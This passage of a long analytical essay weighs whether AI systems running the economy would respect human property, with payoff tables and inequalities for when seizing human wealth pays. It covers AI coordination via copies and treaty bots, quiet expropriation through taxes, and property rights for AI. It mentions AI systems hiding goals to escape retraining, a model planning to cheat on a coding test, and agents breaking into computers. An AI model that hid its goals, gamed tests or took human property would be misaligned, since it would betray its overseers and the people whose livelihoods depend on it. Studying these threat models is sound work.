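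The Saudi payments are some evidence for this, since the king had reason to fear a revolt. But threatening to release a virus is a poor substitute for striking. Strikers can stop work for a day and return when the employer makes an offer, whereas nobody can call off an epidemic, and it would kill the blackmailer's neighbours as readily as his rulers. A government would also try hard to prevent any citizen from carrying out such a threat. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robot army could make revolutions much easier to suppress, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. Their reply is best taken as a reason to build new forms of popular power before the old ones disappear.

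### Keeping the shares but losing control

Owners might keep title to all their property while losing control of it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a coup or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people's work and thought.

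A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she earns a living too. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the importance of this mutual need because we have never seen an economy without it. Even the cruellest governments have needed people, so those people had some influence, and a government that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. An automated state wouldn't need people in this way, so it could neglect their basic needs without collapsing.

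Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI systems one at a time. Suppose a woman owns shares in ten companies through a pension fund. The companies let AI systems choose their suppliers and investments, because rivals that wait for human approval lose business. The fund lets an AI system vote on her behalf, because no employee can keep up with the companies' reports. A court uses AI to examine evidence, and a ministry uses it to draft company law. Each step may be sensible, and she still has all her shares. But if a company cheated her, she might not be able to find out, and a judge might not be able to check whether it had.

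She could also lose most of her wealth without anyone taking her shares. A company could reinvest all its profits and never pay a dividend. Or it could give new shares to others. If the total number of shares grew by 10% a year and she received none, a 1% stake would shrink to 0.15% in twenty years.

Human managers can already mistreat shareholders in these ways. Shareholders can sue, sell to a buyer who will replace the managers, or press for a better law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such remedies would weaken together. Companies that profited from replacing people would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes would make them richer still. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to resist these companies on its citizens' behalf.

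They describe two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich and may even get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment would directly contradict Erdil's third premise, that people will have enough to live on. Relative disempowerment would leave people comfortable but less able to do anything about absolute disempowerment if it began.

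When Patel raised a similar worry in the interview, Besiroglu answered that a peaceful shift would be much less alarming than a war, and that people might benefit from a far larger economy and better technology even if AI systems came to decide most of what happened in the world. Erdil doubted that, even without AI, biological humans would still be making every important decision in a million years. That is probably true, but it doesn't address whether people who need their pensions in 2060 will still have them.

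A peaceful settlement can also leave one side worse off. Patel's example was China's dealings with Britain at the time of the Opium Wars. Accepting Britain's terms may have been better for China than fighting on, but he thought it was worse than never having dealt with Britain at all.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, argues that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because companies might sell less as their customers lose their wages, voters might restrict data centres while their votes still count, or a firm that nobody understands might fail spectacularly. Any of these could slow the process and give people a chance to take back decisions. Relying on such an interruption would be risky, because it might come too late or affect only some countries.

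Kulveit and colleagues also give little weight to existing support for people who can't work. Children and severely disabled people have never had to be useful to receive care. But the voters who support that care mostly have jobs, so we don't yet know whether it would last in a state that needed nobody's work.

People can delegate a decision and still keep control of it. Someone who hires an accountant is still in charge of her money if she can check his work and dismiss him. AI could even give small shareholders more influence. They rarely have time to read company reports or vote, but an AI adviser could read every report and vote as they wished. The woman with the pension fund would keep control as long as she, or someone acting for her, could still overrule the systems that managed her shares.

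## Whether AI systems that run the economy would respect human property

Erdil accepts that AI systems may come to do nearly all the work, hold most of the wealth, and be able to take what people still own if enough of the systems acted together. He told Patel that AI will eventually be much more powerful than people, but that we can't infer from an imbalance of power what the stronger side will do. For example, the United States doesn't invade Guatemala, although it easily could.

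Patel suggested that Guatemala isn't worth much to the United States. Erdil thought there was more to it, and gave the reasoning behind his fifth premise. He said AI systems will grow up inside existing rules, would lose a lot by breaking them, and would gain little by taking the small amount of property people still hold. Besiroglu added that AI systems would do much better by using existing markets and supply chains than by setting up on an island. They would then rely on the same contracts and courts as everyone else.

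### What taking the rest would cost

Erdil gave no numbers, but we can write his argument as an inequality. Let s be people's share of all wealth, so that AI systems own 1 − s. If they take everything people own, they gain s. Suppose that doing so also costs them a fraction d of their own wealth, because people fight back, trade breaks down or investors lose confidence. That loss is d × (1 − s), so taking pays only if

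d < s / (1 − s)

| People's share of wealth | Loss at which taking stops paying |
|---|---|
| 90% | No loss is large enough |
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

If people own 1% of all wealth, AI systems that took it would be worse off if they lost more than about 1% of their own wealth as a result. But if people own 90%, AI systems would gain from taking it even if they lost everything they already had. Erdil's argument therefore works only after people's share has become small. It doesn't apply to the arrangement in *Life after work*, where people own nearly everything and something else would have to keep their AI servants loyal.

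A risk of failure has the same effect as a certain loss. If a rebellion would either win everything or lose everything, AI systems would gain on average only if their chance of winning were above 1 − s, which is 99% when people own 1%. Assadi applies similar reasoning to an AI system whose only goal is to have paperclips. Ideally it would own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but it might get more of them by taking a job and spending its wages on paperclips than by joining a revolution that could fail.

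However, taking a small share may also do less damage. Seizing half the world's property would disrupt almost every business, while seizing 1% of it from owners who produce nothing might disrupt none. If damage is proportional to the amount taken, taking a share of any size is profitable as long as each dollar taken costs the takers less than a dollar. Erdil's argument therefore requires a small seizure to do disproportionate damage, which it could do by frightening other owners. But if every AI system understood that the exception applied only to humans, this damage might be close to zero, and even a tiny share would be worth taking.

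The inequality also treats AI systems as a single group. A smaller group would have more to gain relative to what it owns. If AI systems with 5% of the world's wealth took the 1% that people own, they would become 20% richer, and others would bear most of the harm from any loss of confidence. Those others would then have a reason to stop them, and Assadi suggested in the AXRP interview that AI systems might police one another for this reason.

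AI systems could gain safety as well as wealth by getting rid of people. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, thought that early AI systems' main reason for doing so would be that people might stop them or build rival systems. If AI systems valued safety from these threats at 2% of their wealth, they would accept a loss of about 3% instead of 1%. This weakens the hope that people could protect their property by being able to do a lot of damage. AI systems would lose more in an attack if people had that ability, but they would also have a reason to attack first.

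### Whether weaker AI systems would expect to be next

Assadi doesn't think AI systems would see taking human property as an exception that applied only to humans. On the AXRP podcast, he imagined three grades of AI, from A systems, the least capable, to C systems, the most capable. All three do some of the work, and people are less capable than any of them. If the stronger systems took people's property, the A systems would become the least capable owners left and could expect their property to be taken too.

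Filan's objection to the Alaska argument also applies here. The stronger systems could exclude people and keep trading with the A systems, which would still produce something. Assadi again replies that the A systems would one day be obsolete too, and would still own whatever they had saved.

This reply assumes that AI systems expect to become useless. Filan could imagine progress ending once engineers had found every improvement physics allows. Assadi thought fashions might still change, so that the systems best at making one year's rubber bracelets would not be the best at making the next year's. Upgrades are a more serious problem for Assadi, because an A system that can count on becoming a B system has little to fear from a rule against useless owners. He asked why people couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan expected that to be harder, because engineers can design AI to be easy to upgrade,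 but the brain didn't evolve to be. If Filan is right, the rule would harm only people, and the A systems could safely accept it.

Some AI systems might also be so far ahead that they never expect to lose their property. Assadi thinks even they might leave human property alone, because the weaker systems could respond to a seizure with something like a general strike. Suppose the strongest systems receive 59% of all income, weaker ones 40% and people 1%. The strongest take the 1%. If the weaker systems are now less sure of keeping what they earn and demand 3% more pay, the strongest lose 1.2% of all income, which is more than they gained.

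Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might wreck those computers first, since a computer is much easier to ruin than a field. He also expected the economy to keep needing small, cheap systems for repetitive work, so the winners would have to build more of them. They agreed that nobody knows how well guarded the computers would be. A strike also requires workers who can refuse to work, and an AI system that its owner can retrain or switch off may not be able to refuse.

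Filan argued that if fear of setting a bad example for stronger beings were a powerful motive, people would stop killing pigs in case AI systems one day treated people the same way. Assadi replied that most people have never thought of this, whereas AI systems would always know that better ones were coming. He added that animals kill too, so they aren't keeping their side of any bargain. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, who have certainly thought about this, are not vegetarian. One person's diet has almost no effect on how AI systems will behave, but an AI system could likewise reason that one small theft would have almost no effect on how stronger systems behave.

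A first theft could also make later ones more likely. Filan worried that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. He imagined that each AI system had a 0.5% chance of breaking them. If 200 systems were powerful enough to do so and acted independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. People's safety would then depend more on whether the other systems punished the thief or copied it than on how restrained the average system was.

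### Copies, treaties and a single winner

Patel thought AI systems would coordinate more easily with one another than with people, partly because many of them would be copies. Erdil doubted that "all AI" is a natural group. He suggested a comparison with young people, who could also take over the economy if they acted together but don't.

Copies of an AI system have the same abilities and ways of thinking, but their goals determine whether they are on the same side. If the system's goal is for there to be more forests, its copies share that goal, and it doesn't matter which of them controls the land. But copies of a system whose goal is to get money for itself are rivals.

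Assadi expects AI systems that aren't copies to still face two familiar obstacles, neither caused by a lack of intelligence. The first is hidden information, since a group planning to divide up human property might not know how many computers each member really had. The second is that members can't bind themselves to keep their promises, so the strongest could agree to equal shares and then keep everything.

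Some people expect AI systems to get round this by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts that would be enough, because a neural network is a huge collection of numbers, and even the system itself can't read its intentions from them. A more promising idea is a *treaty bot*, an AI system that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. But one party could hide a back door in the bot, and a less capable party might not be able to inspect the bot properly.

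Filan thought AI systems would still have advantages over people. Developers can keep records of how they trained a system, so two systems could check how similar they were. They might also simulate each other. Assadi agreed this would be useful and said that before starting a business with someone, he would love to run that person through a thousand scenarios to see whether they would commit fraud. A system dealing with a copy of itself would have little need for simulations, since it could consider what it would do in the copy's place.

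An economy could therefore have billions of AI workers but only a few independent parties. Suppose there are five models, the copies of each model act as a group, and each group owns 19.8% of the world, while people own 1%. One group could become 5% richer by taking everything people own. Or all five could share it, and an agreement among five parties is much easier to reach and monitor than one among a billion. Each group would still have to worry that the other four might turn on it, but that risk would exist whether or not they had robbed people first, so it does little to protect people.

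Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one system overtakes everyone else, because there would then be no other systems to alarm. That could happen if AI improved its own software faster and faster. In the model he uses, this depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and dies out if it is below. He thought recent figures for AI were about as likely to be above one as below it. But those figures come from years when researchers also had more chips and data each year, and runaway improvement would happen too fast for anyone to add much of either. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of runaway improvement at 5 to 10%.

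Many AI systems could also cooperate much better than people do, though not perfectly. Assadi doesn't think this alone would make them take people's property. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may not understand how Amazon works, but it doesn't take his ice cream. People do take what they like from ants, but Assadi, following Katja Grace, attributes this to the fact that we can't talk to them. If we could explain the job, we might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes.

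But the ice cream seller also has a government stronger than Amazon to stop the company from robbing him. If AI systems did nearly all the work, including that of the police and the courts, people could not rely on a stronger third party to step in.

### Bargains that strip the weaker side

Besiroglu told Patel that even if AI systems had a lot to gain from dominating people, a war would be inefficient, and the two sides should prefer to negotiate. He said that opposed interests lead to war only when something else goes wrong, such as each side misjudging the other's strength, or one side treating a piece of land as sacred and refusing to trade any of it.

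Patel thought this was a good argument against expecting people to attack data centres with spears and machetes. But he still worried about property, because people who knew they were outmatched might accept "meager concessions".

A peaceful settlement with AI systems could still leave people with very little. Suppose people own property worth 100, and AI systems would have a 95% chance of winning it in a war. The war would cost the AI systems 10 and people 3, so the AI systems could expect 95 − 10 = 85 from fighting, and people could expect 5 − 3 = 2. Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement that leaves people with between 2 and 15. If both sides understand the odds, they avoid the war, but people still lose at least 85% of what they own.

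In this example, people keep more only if they become harder to defeat or if the AI systems would lose more from a war. The wastefulness of war explains why the two sides would settle, but they wouldn't necessarily settle on the existing division of property.

### Taking a little at a time

AI systems could also seize some human property without demanding a settlement. When Filan asked about partial seizures in the AXRP interview, Assadi conceded that they can be economically rational, though he didn't call them just. He expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of people and AI, and some people to lose their property in them. He thought people who fought AI systems and lost might still keep something, though less than they were entitled to.

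A tax or fee would attract less attention than a war. If an asset's value only kept pace with prices, a 3% annual charge would take 60% of it in thirty years. Owners are used to such charges, so a new one might do almost none of the damage to confidence that Erdil's argument relies on.

The charge wouldn't have to mention humans. A heavy tax on farmland and housing would fall mostly on people, because AI systems don't need food or housing. Court procedures could have the same effect. If every owner had one second to contest a claim, only those with an AI lawyer could do so, even though the rule would be the same for everyone. Assadi's argument offers some protection against a tax on owners who don't work, since obsolete AI systems would have to pay it too, but none against a tax on housing.

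People might also consent to give up their property. *On owning galaxies*, an essay that argues against the idea that today's AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies, warns that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. An owner would be safer with her own AI adviser, if it was as capable as the AI seeking her property and acted in her interest.

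### Whether they would keep human law

*On owning galaxies* goes further and argues that human property law would not survive. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while somebody powerful enforces them. It gives the example of the head of an AI company whose system obeys him personally. He would be very unlikely to step down if the board told him it had the legal right to dismiss him.

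The essay also responds to Assadi that many AI systems might well find it useful to honour one another's property, but could do so under their own agreements, which would not include people. AI systems would have their own way of marking property, as different from human contracts as those are from dogs marking trees.

Assadi replies that "AI against humans" is only one of many ways to divide the world. If AI systems enter the economy gradually, many organisations will contain both, and conflicts could just as easily set one mixed group against another. That seems likely for some time. If an AI system's savings were in the same investment fund as a teacher's pension, nobody could cancel the teacher's claim without first working out who owned what, and doing so might alarm the fund's other investors.

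But this protection would weaken as AI systems came to own and trade more among themselves. An AI system could also support a rule against human owners without any risk that the rule would later apply to it. A rule against useless owners would carry that risk, because the system could become useless itself.

In *AI and the Human Condition*, the Stratechery essay that Zvi quoted, Ben Thompson thinks people are more likely to lose control of such capable AI than to keep governing it with today's property law. He also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if AI brought so much abundance that everybody had everything they wanted. It would matter if the owners could change their minds, because people who rely on the owners' choice to supply them are in a weaker position than people who can insist on being supplied.

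Even well-meaning AI might not keep the present distribution of wealth. *On owning galaxies* argues that an AI acting in humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the fortunes that existed when it arrived. This would hurt large shareholders, but many people with little capital would probably gain. So if human property law failed, whether people were left destitute would depend on why it failed.

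In a comment under the essay, the writer Scott Alexander argues that existing property rights could survive. AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. He expects these documents to keep including instructions to serve users well and obey national law. A chief executive who wanted the models to follow his own wishes instead would need help from many employees, any of whom could expose him. Property rights might then survive because the law already recognises them and nobody has time to replace them.

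Alexander calls this one of many possible scenarios, and says that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Others replied that companies wrote these documents for chatbots, and that models trained on them still cheat at programming tasks. Another commenter, who defends the idea that people could own galaxies, put the probability that a superintelligent AI would not care about property rights at more than 90%. Even an AI that obeyed the law would protect owners only as long as the law did, and whoever controlled the legislature could change it.

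Whether AI systems would respect a property claim also depends on its size. Zvi asks why anyone should expect them to respect private property without limit, even when it includes whole galaxies. By the inequality, a claim on half of everything would be worth taking almost however hard that was, while a house and a pension would barely be worth the trouble. Someone who wants only a comfortable retirement therefore has better reason to hope that AI systems would leave her property alone than someone who wants a galaxy.

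### How much depends on what AI systems want

When people own only 1% of the wealth, what AI systems want could easily decide whether they take it, even though the cost-benefit argument seems to work for any AI systems that find wealth useful. If they cared about people enough to give up 1% of their wealth for them, they would leave people's property alone even if taking it cost nothing, but if they slightly disliked people, they might take it at a loss. Assadi told AXRP that he doesn't rule out nationalist ideologies among AI systems, and many wars have left the winners poorer.

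Erdil told Patel that the biggest argument against a takeover was probably the character of existing AI systems, and asked whether Patel could imagine them attempting one. Patel mentioned an OpenAI paper in which a model, given a coding problem, planned in its written reasoning to cheat on it. Erdil compared this to giving students a test with the answers printed on the back. The comparison makes the cheating look like ordinary human behaviour, but Patel pointed out that this also includes the behaviour of people like Cortés, who conquered the Aztec Empire.

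Good behaviour by today's systems might not last, either. Assadi expects the first AI systems to be quite easy to align, but he expects their values to drift as people and AI systems build new generations of AI and copy the most successful systems. He relies on property law because it might still restrain systems that no longer shared their makers' values. Erdil uses evidence from systems that have almost no power to draw a conclusion about their distant successors.

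Bad behaviour by today's systems would also be hard to interpret. Suppose that AI agents in a test broke into another company's computers without permission. Ignoring a boundary around somebody else's property would count against relying on their good character. But it wouldn't show that they wanted to own things or take over, since they might only have been trying to get a better score. And if they had no savings, wages or contracts to lose, we couldn't infer from their behaviour whether AI systems with a stake in the rules would follow them.

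## Whether giving AI systems property rights would protect human owners

An AI system that owns nothing has little to lose if property law collapses. Some writers therefore propose letting AI systems own property, which would give them a stake in preserving the laws that also protect human owners. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer, since companies can own property and aren't generally thought to have feelings.

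In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which companies already have. The proposal is meant for systems of roughly human ability that can plan ahead and whose goals differ from their owners'. Today's systems are too weak to need such rights, since people can switch them off. Rights would also not restrain a system so powerful that it could attack people without risk to itself.

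Salib and Goldstein think AI systems should not have rights to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights could make the systems much more powerful or hide how powerful they are. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They point out that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless.

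### A game between people and AI systems

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, which can retrain or delete it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and those of a possible replacement overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to switch. A system that can foresee this has reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first.

Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game with two players. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are illustrative:

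| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI systems don't attack, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI systems attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for people whatever the AI systems do, and the same is true for the AI systems. Both sides attack and each get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

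Threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose people put AI systems to work instead of destroying them, and the two sides divide the 5,000 that a successful attack is worth. The AI systems will obey if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people will agree if they keep more than 3,000. But if a successful attack is worth only 3,999, no division satisfies both sides, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. AI systems might also doubt the promise not to delete them, because people would gain by breaking it.

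Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

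This total isn't discounted for impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just require more trades, but the trades would also have to happen quickly enough. If both sides value each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's, even an endless series of trades is worth only twenty times the first year's gains. They would need at least 84 trades a year to make peace worth more than 5,000.

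Either side could still start a war because it fears being attacked. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, trading is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, that likelihood only has to be more than one in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to cooperate.

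### Owners with nothing to trade

The model also requires that nobody know when trade will end. If AI systems could predict the year they would stop needing people, they would have reason to attack that year, and people would have reason to attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once people have nothing to offer. They hope that comparative advantage will postpone this, but whether it does depends on what AI systems are short of. If they are short of computer chips, they might pay people to maintain their servers, because people can live without chips. If they are short of energy, keeping people alive would use energy that the AI systems need.

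This proposal would work particularly badly under Erdil's third premise, because people would own a lot while nobody needed their work. AI systems would gain much by seizing human property and lose little by ending trade. People could still rent out their land and computers, but AI systems that seized these could use them without paying rent. Rent paid to idle owners has the same weakness as the right not to be deleted, since one side would gain by ending it.

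Assadi's version doesn't require AI systems to want human labour, because he expects those with savings to protect human property for fear that their own would be taken next. They might not be afraid, though, if they thought only humans would lose property. He also argues that denying AI systems rights would encourage them to unite against people, as slaves have united against free people. In 1804, after Haiti's former slaves had won independence, their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there. AI systems that owned property might instead side with their human business partners. The comparison is uncertain, because enslaved people wanted freedom whatever their owners taught them, while an AI system's wishes may depend heavily on its training.

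Assadi would bring AI systems into property law as they gradually enter the economy, and he thinks his proposal would work better the more slowly they enter. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment that offers him some support. Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein use this as evidence about trade, but the participants had a financial stake in peace without buying anyone's labour. AI systems might not respond to such a stake the way people do.

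### Fewer reasons to lie

A third version of the proposal would free AI systems earlier, when they can plan and act on their own but can't yet overpower people. At present, a system with a goal its developer dislikes has a reason to hide it, because it could expect to be retrained if it revealed the goal. If it could lawfully earn money and spend it on that goal, it could reveal the goal and negotiate. Supporters of this version would still keep some controls on AI systems.

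An AI system that benefits from owning property might benefit even more if it also evaded taxes. Whatever the law forbids, a system that would gain from breaking it has a reason to lie. Supporters of AI property rights reply that people also have conflicting interests, and most of them find crime a poor way to get ahead. This is reasonable as long as the authorities can catch most offenders, so property rights would make detecting deception less important but still necessary.

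If developers could still retrain an AI system before it received property rights, the system would have a strong reason to hide any unwelcome goal until then. To remove that reason, the promise of rights would have to cover systems that admitted to such goals, which are the systems developers would least want to set free.

### What AI wages would cost human owners

All three versions conflict with the premise that people will live on their capital. People who own AI systems would live on what the systems earn, so any wages the systems keep would reduce their owners' income.

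Suppose a fully automated economy produces 100 units a year after subtracting wear and tear. The work of AI systems accounts for 60, and the buildings, computers and other equipment they use account for the other 40.

| | People receive | AI systems receive |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are property | 100 | 0 |
| AI systems keep all their wages | 40 | 60 |
| AI systems send half their wages to their developers | 70 | 30 |

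A household that earned 30% a year on $50,000 of capital when AI systems were property would earn 12% if the systems kept all their wages. Its annual income from that capital would fall from $15,000 to $6,000. If the systems sent half their wages to their developers, people as a whole would recover part of the loss, but the money would go to the developers' shareholders. A household with no shares in those companies might get none of it.

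Property rights for AI might still be worth this cost. Someone who could live on 40 might well prefer a secure 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, especially if she could never work again. But if she cared only about her average income, even rights that made her property completely safe would be worth it only if her chance of keeping her property without them was below 40%.

The figure of 60 is roughly what human workers receive today, but AI wages might be much lower. If AI systems could copy themselves freely, competition between copies would push their wages down towards the cost of running them. Most of the income would then go to the owners of computers, and AI systems would have little to lose. Salib and Goldstein's limit on copying would keep AI wages higher. This would give the systems a larger stake in the law, but it would cost human owners more.

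AI systems could also come to own nearly everything without stealing any of it. Suppose people start with all the capital, 400 units, and yearly output is always a quarter of the capital stock. People receive and spend 40 units a year, while AI systems receive and reinvest the rest. After ten years people own 17% of the capital, and after twenty years they own 2%, though their income hasn't fallen. If AI systems had remained property and people had spent the same amount, the economy would have grown just as fast and people would still own all the capital.

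Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems could use their wealth to buy weapons or make themselves more capable, but reply that even a rich system would compare the gains from an attack with those from continued trade. They would also make an AI system's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous to people. That condition would be hardest to enforce when AI systems owned 98% of the capital, but by Erdil's reasoning, people's remaining 2% would hardly be worth stealing. Property rights for AI would thus replace the world of *Life after work* with the one Erdil described to Patel, in which AI systems collect most of the income.

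### Whether the stake would last

The risk of losing its savings restrains an AI system only if the system cares about them, and training can change what it cares about. If a developer trained a system to have no interest in money, its savings would give it no reason to defend property law. A new version of the system might also take over the old one's bank account but have different goals.

One reply is that a developer with such precise control could train the system not to steal. Property rights would then be a safeguard for cases where training fails. But training might partly succeed, removing a system's interest in wages while leaving some other goal that human property would help it achieve. A law against retraining AI systems without their consent would make their stake more durable but also stop developers from correcting dangerous ones.

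Developers also need a reason to build systems that keep their own wages. Assadi expects developers to train systems that willingly send back enough money to cover their training and running costs. He thinks only an aligned system would do this, so property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the systems' goals as given. Companies might find it easier to sell systems too limited to qualify for rights, or to move to a country that didn't grant any, than to solve alignment.

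Assadi's two aims also conflict, because the more of its earnings a system sends to its developer, the less it saves and the less it has to lose if property law collapses. A system could repay a fixed debt to its developer and keep the rest, but developers often replace their models within a year or two, which might not leave enough time to repay the debt and then build up savings.

### AI systems as owners under current law

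American law treats AI systems as property, so whatever they earn belongs to their owners, and they can't make contracts that a court would enforce. Legislators could change this by making AI systems legal persons, a status that companies, ships and cities already have. But several American states are moving against granting AI systems that status.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) examines the first two state laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and also for plants, the weather and astronomical objects (Utah Code, *Legal personhood restricted*, 2024). *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* (Straight Arrow News) counts North Dakota as a third state, but Liebman notes that legislators there removed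 the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill introduced in the state legislature, would prevent AI systems from owning or controlling any property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Everything an AI system produced would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. In the example above, people would receive all 100 units. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, a committee held hearings in October and November 2025. The bill was still in committee in April 2026.

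A bill summary from the Missouri House of Representatives describes a similar ban on ownership. In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) also list bills against AI personhood in Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Washington. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told a reporter that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would".

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns mainly for animals, has sued Utah, arguing that the state's personhood law is unconstitutional, according to the forum post *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences*.

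AI systems might still gain control of property through companies. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI operates. Ohio's bill is meant to prevent this by barring AI systems from serving as directors or managers. But a company could appoint a human director who did whatever an AI system recommended. The system would then control property without owning it, and would have no legal claim if the director stopped following its recommendations. It would therefore lack the stake in property law that Assadi, Salib and Goldstein want to give it.

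## The cost of delay weighed against the risks of haste

If the first five premises hold, people will be much better off once machines do all the work, and they lose something with every year of delay. Erdil's sixth premise is that this loss outweighs any safety that delay might bring. He and Besiroglu gave Patel two estimates of the loss, one in consumption and one in lives.

### What a year of delay costs

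Besiroglu said people might give up tens of trillions of dollars of consumption to bring full automation forward by a year. He based this on simple models in which extra money matters less to people as they get richer.

His figure is consistent with a rough calculation. World consumption is about $80 trillion a year. Suppose full automation multiplies everyone's consumption by ten. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, people would give up 90% of one year's consumption, or $72 trillion, to gain one more year at the higher level. Economists often assume that satisfaction levels off faster, so that doubling someone's consumption adds half as much satisfaction as unlimited wealth would. People would then give up 47%, or about $38 trillion. Both figures would be lower if most of the gain went to a few owners.

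Erdil said each year of delay might mean the deaths of 100 million people alive today, or perhaps 150 or 200 million, and that people sometimes value a life at as much as $10 million. At that value, 100 million lives come to $1,000 trillion, which is at least ten times Besiroglu's estimate and about nine times what the world produces in a year.

Both of Erdil's numbers look too high. The United Nations counts about 60 million deaths a year worldwide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. The number will rise as the world's population ages, but 200 million is more than three times the present figure.

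The $10 million figure applies to rich countries. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses it for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or six times the average American's annual consumption. The average person in the world consumes about $10,000 a year, so the same multiple gives $60,000 per year of life. If each of the 62 million people who die loses ten years of life, the total is about $37 trillion, close to Besiroglu's estimate for consumption. It would be several times higher if AI could give old people many more healthy years.

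### A break-even for one year

Comparing the lives lost to delay with those lost to a catastrophe avoids putting a monetary value on them. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so 62 million deaths a year is about 0.75% of them. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 83 million people on average, more than the 62 million who would die during the delay. If the risk fell only to 9.5%, the delay would save about 41 million, so hurrying would be better.

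The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions behind it:

| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death, and the catastrophe kills everyone | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent only half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| A death now costs 10 years of life, a death in the catastrophe 40 | 0.19 points |
| The catastrophe kills only half of all people | 1.5 points |
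| 100 billion future people count as well | 0.06 points |

The assumption that most favours speed is that AI would prevent every death. Even perfect medicine wouldn't stop every murder or car crash, and cures don't reach everyone who needs them. Malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, although it is cheap to prevent and treat. The ages of the dead also matter, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. This difference would shrink if AI could make the old young again.

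By the break-even calculation, someone who cares only about people alive today should still want a year of preparation if they think it would lower the risk by a full percentage point. So opposing a speed-up doesn't require a long-term view in which people not yet born count for a lot, as Erdil claimed to Patel that it does.

Counting future people makes the case for patience much stronger, as the last row shows. In the 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered the people who could live if humanity settled other galaxies. Every second of delay wastes starlight that could have supported enormous numbers of them. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more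 than ten million years.

### How much risk growth is worth

Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a number he made up for illustration. In this model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption in the United States today. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption improves their lives less while an extra year of life becomes more valuable.

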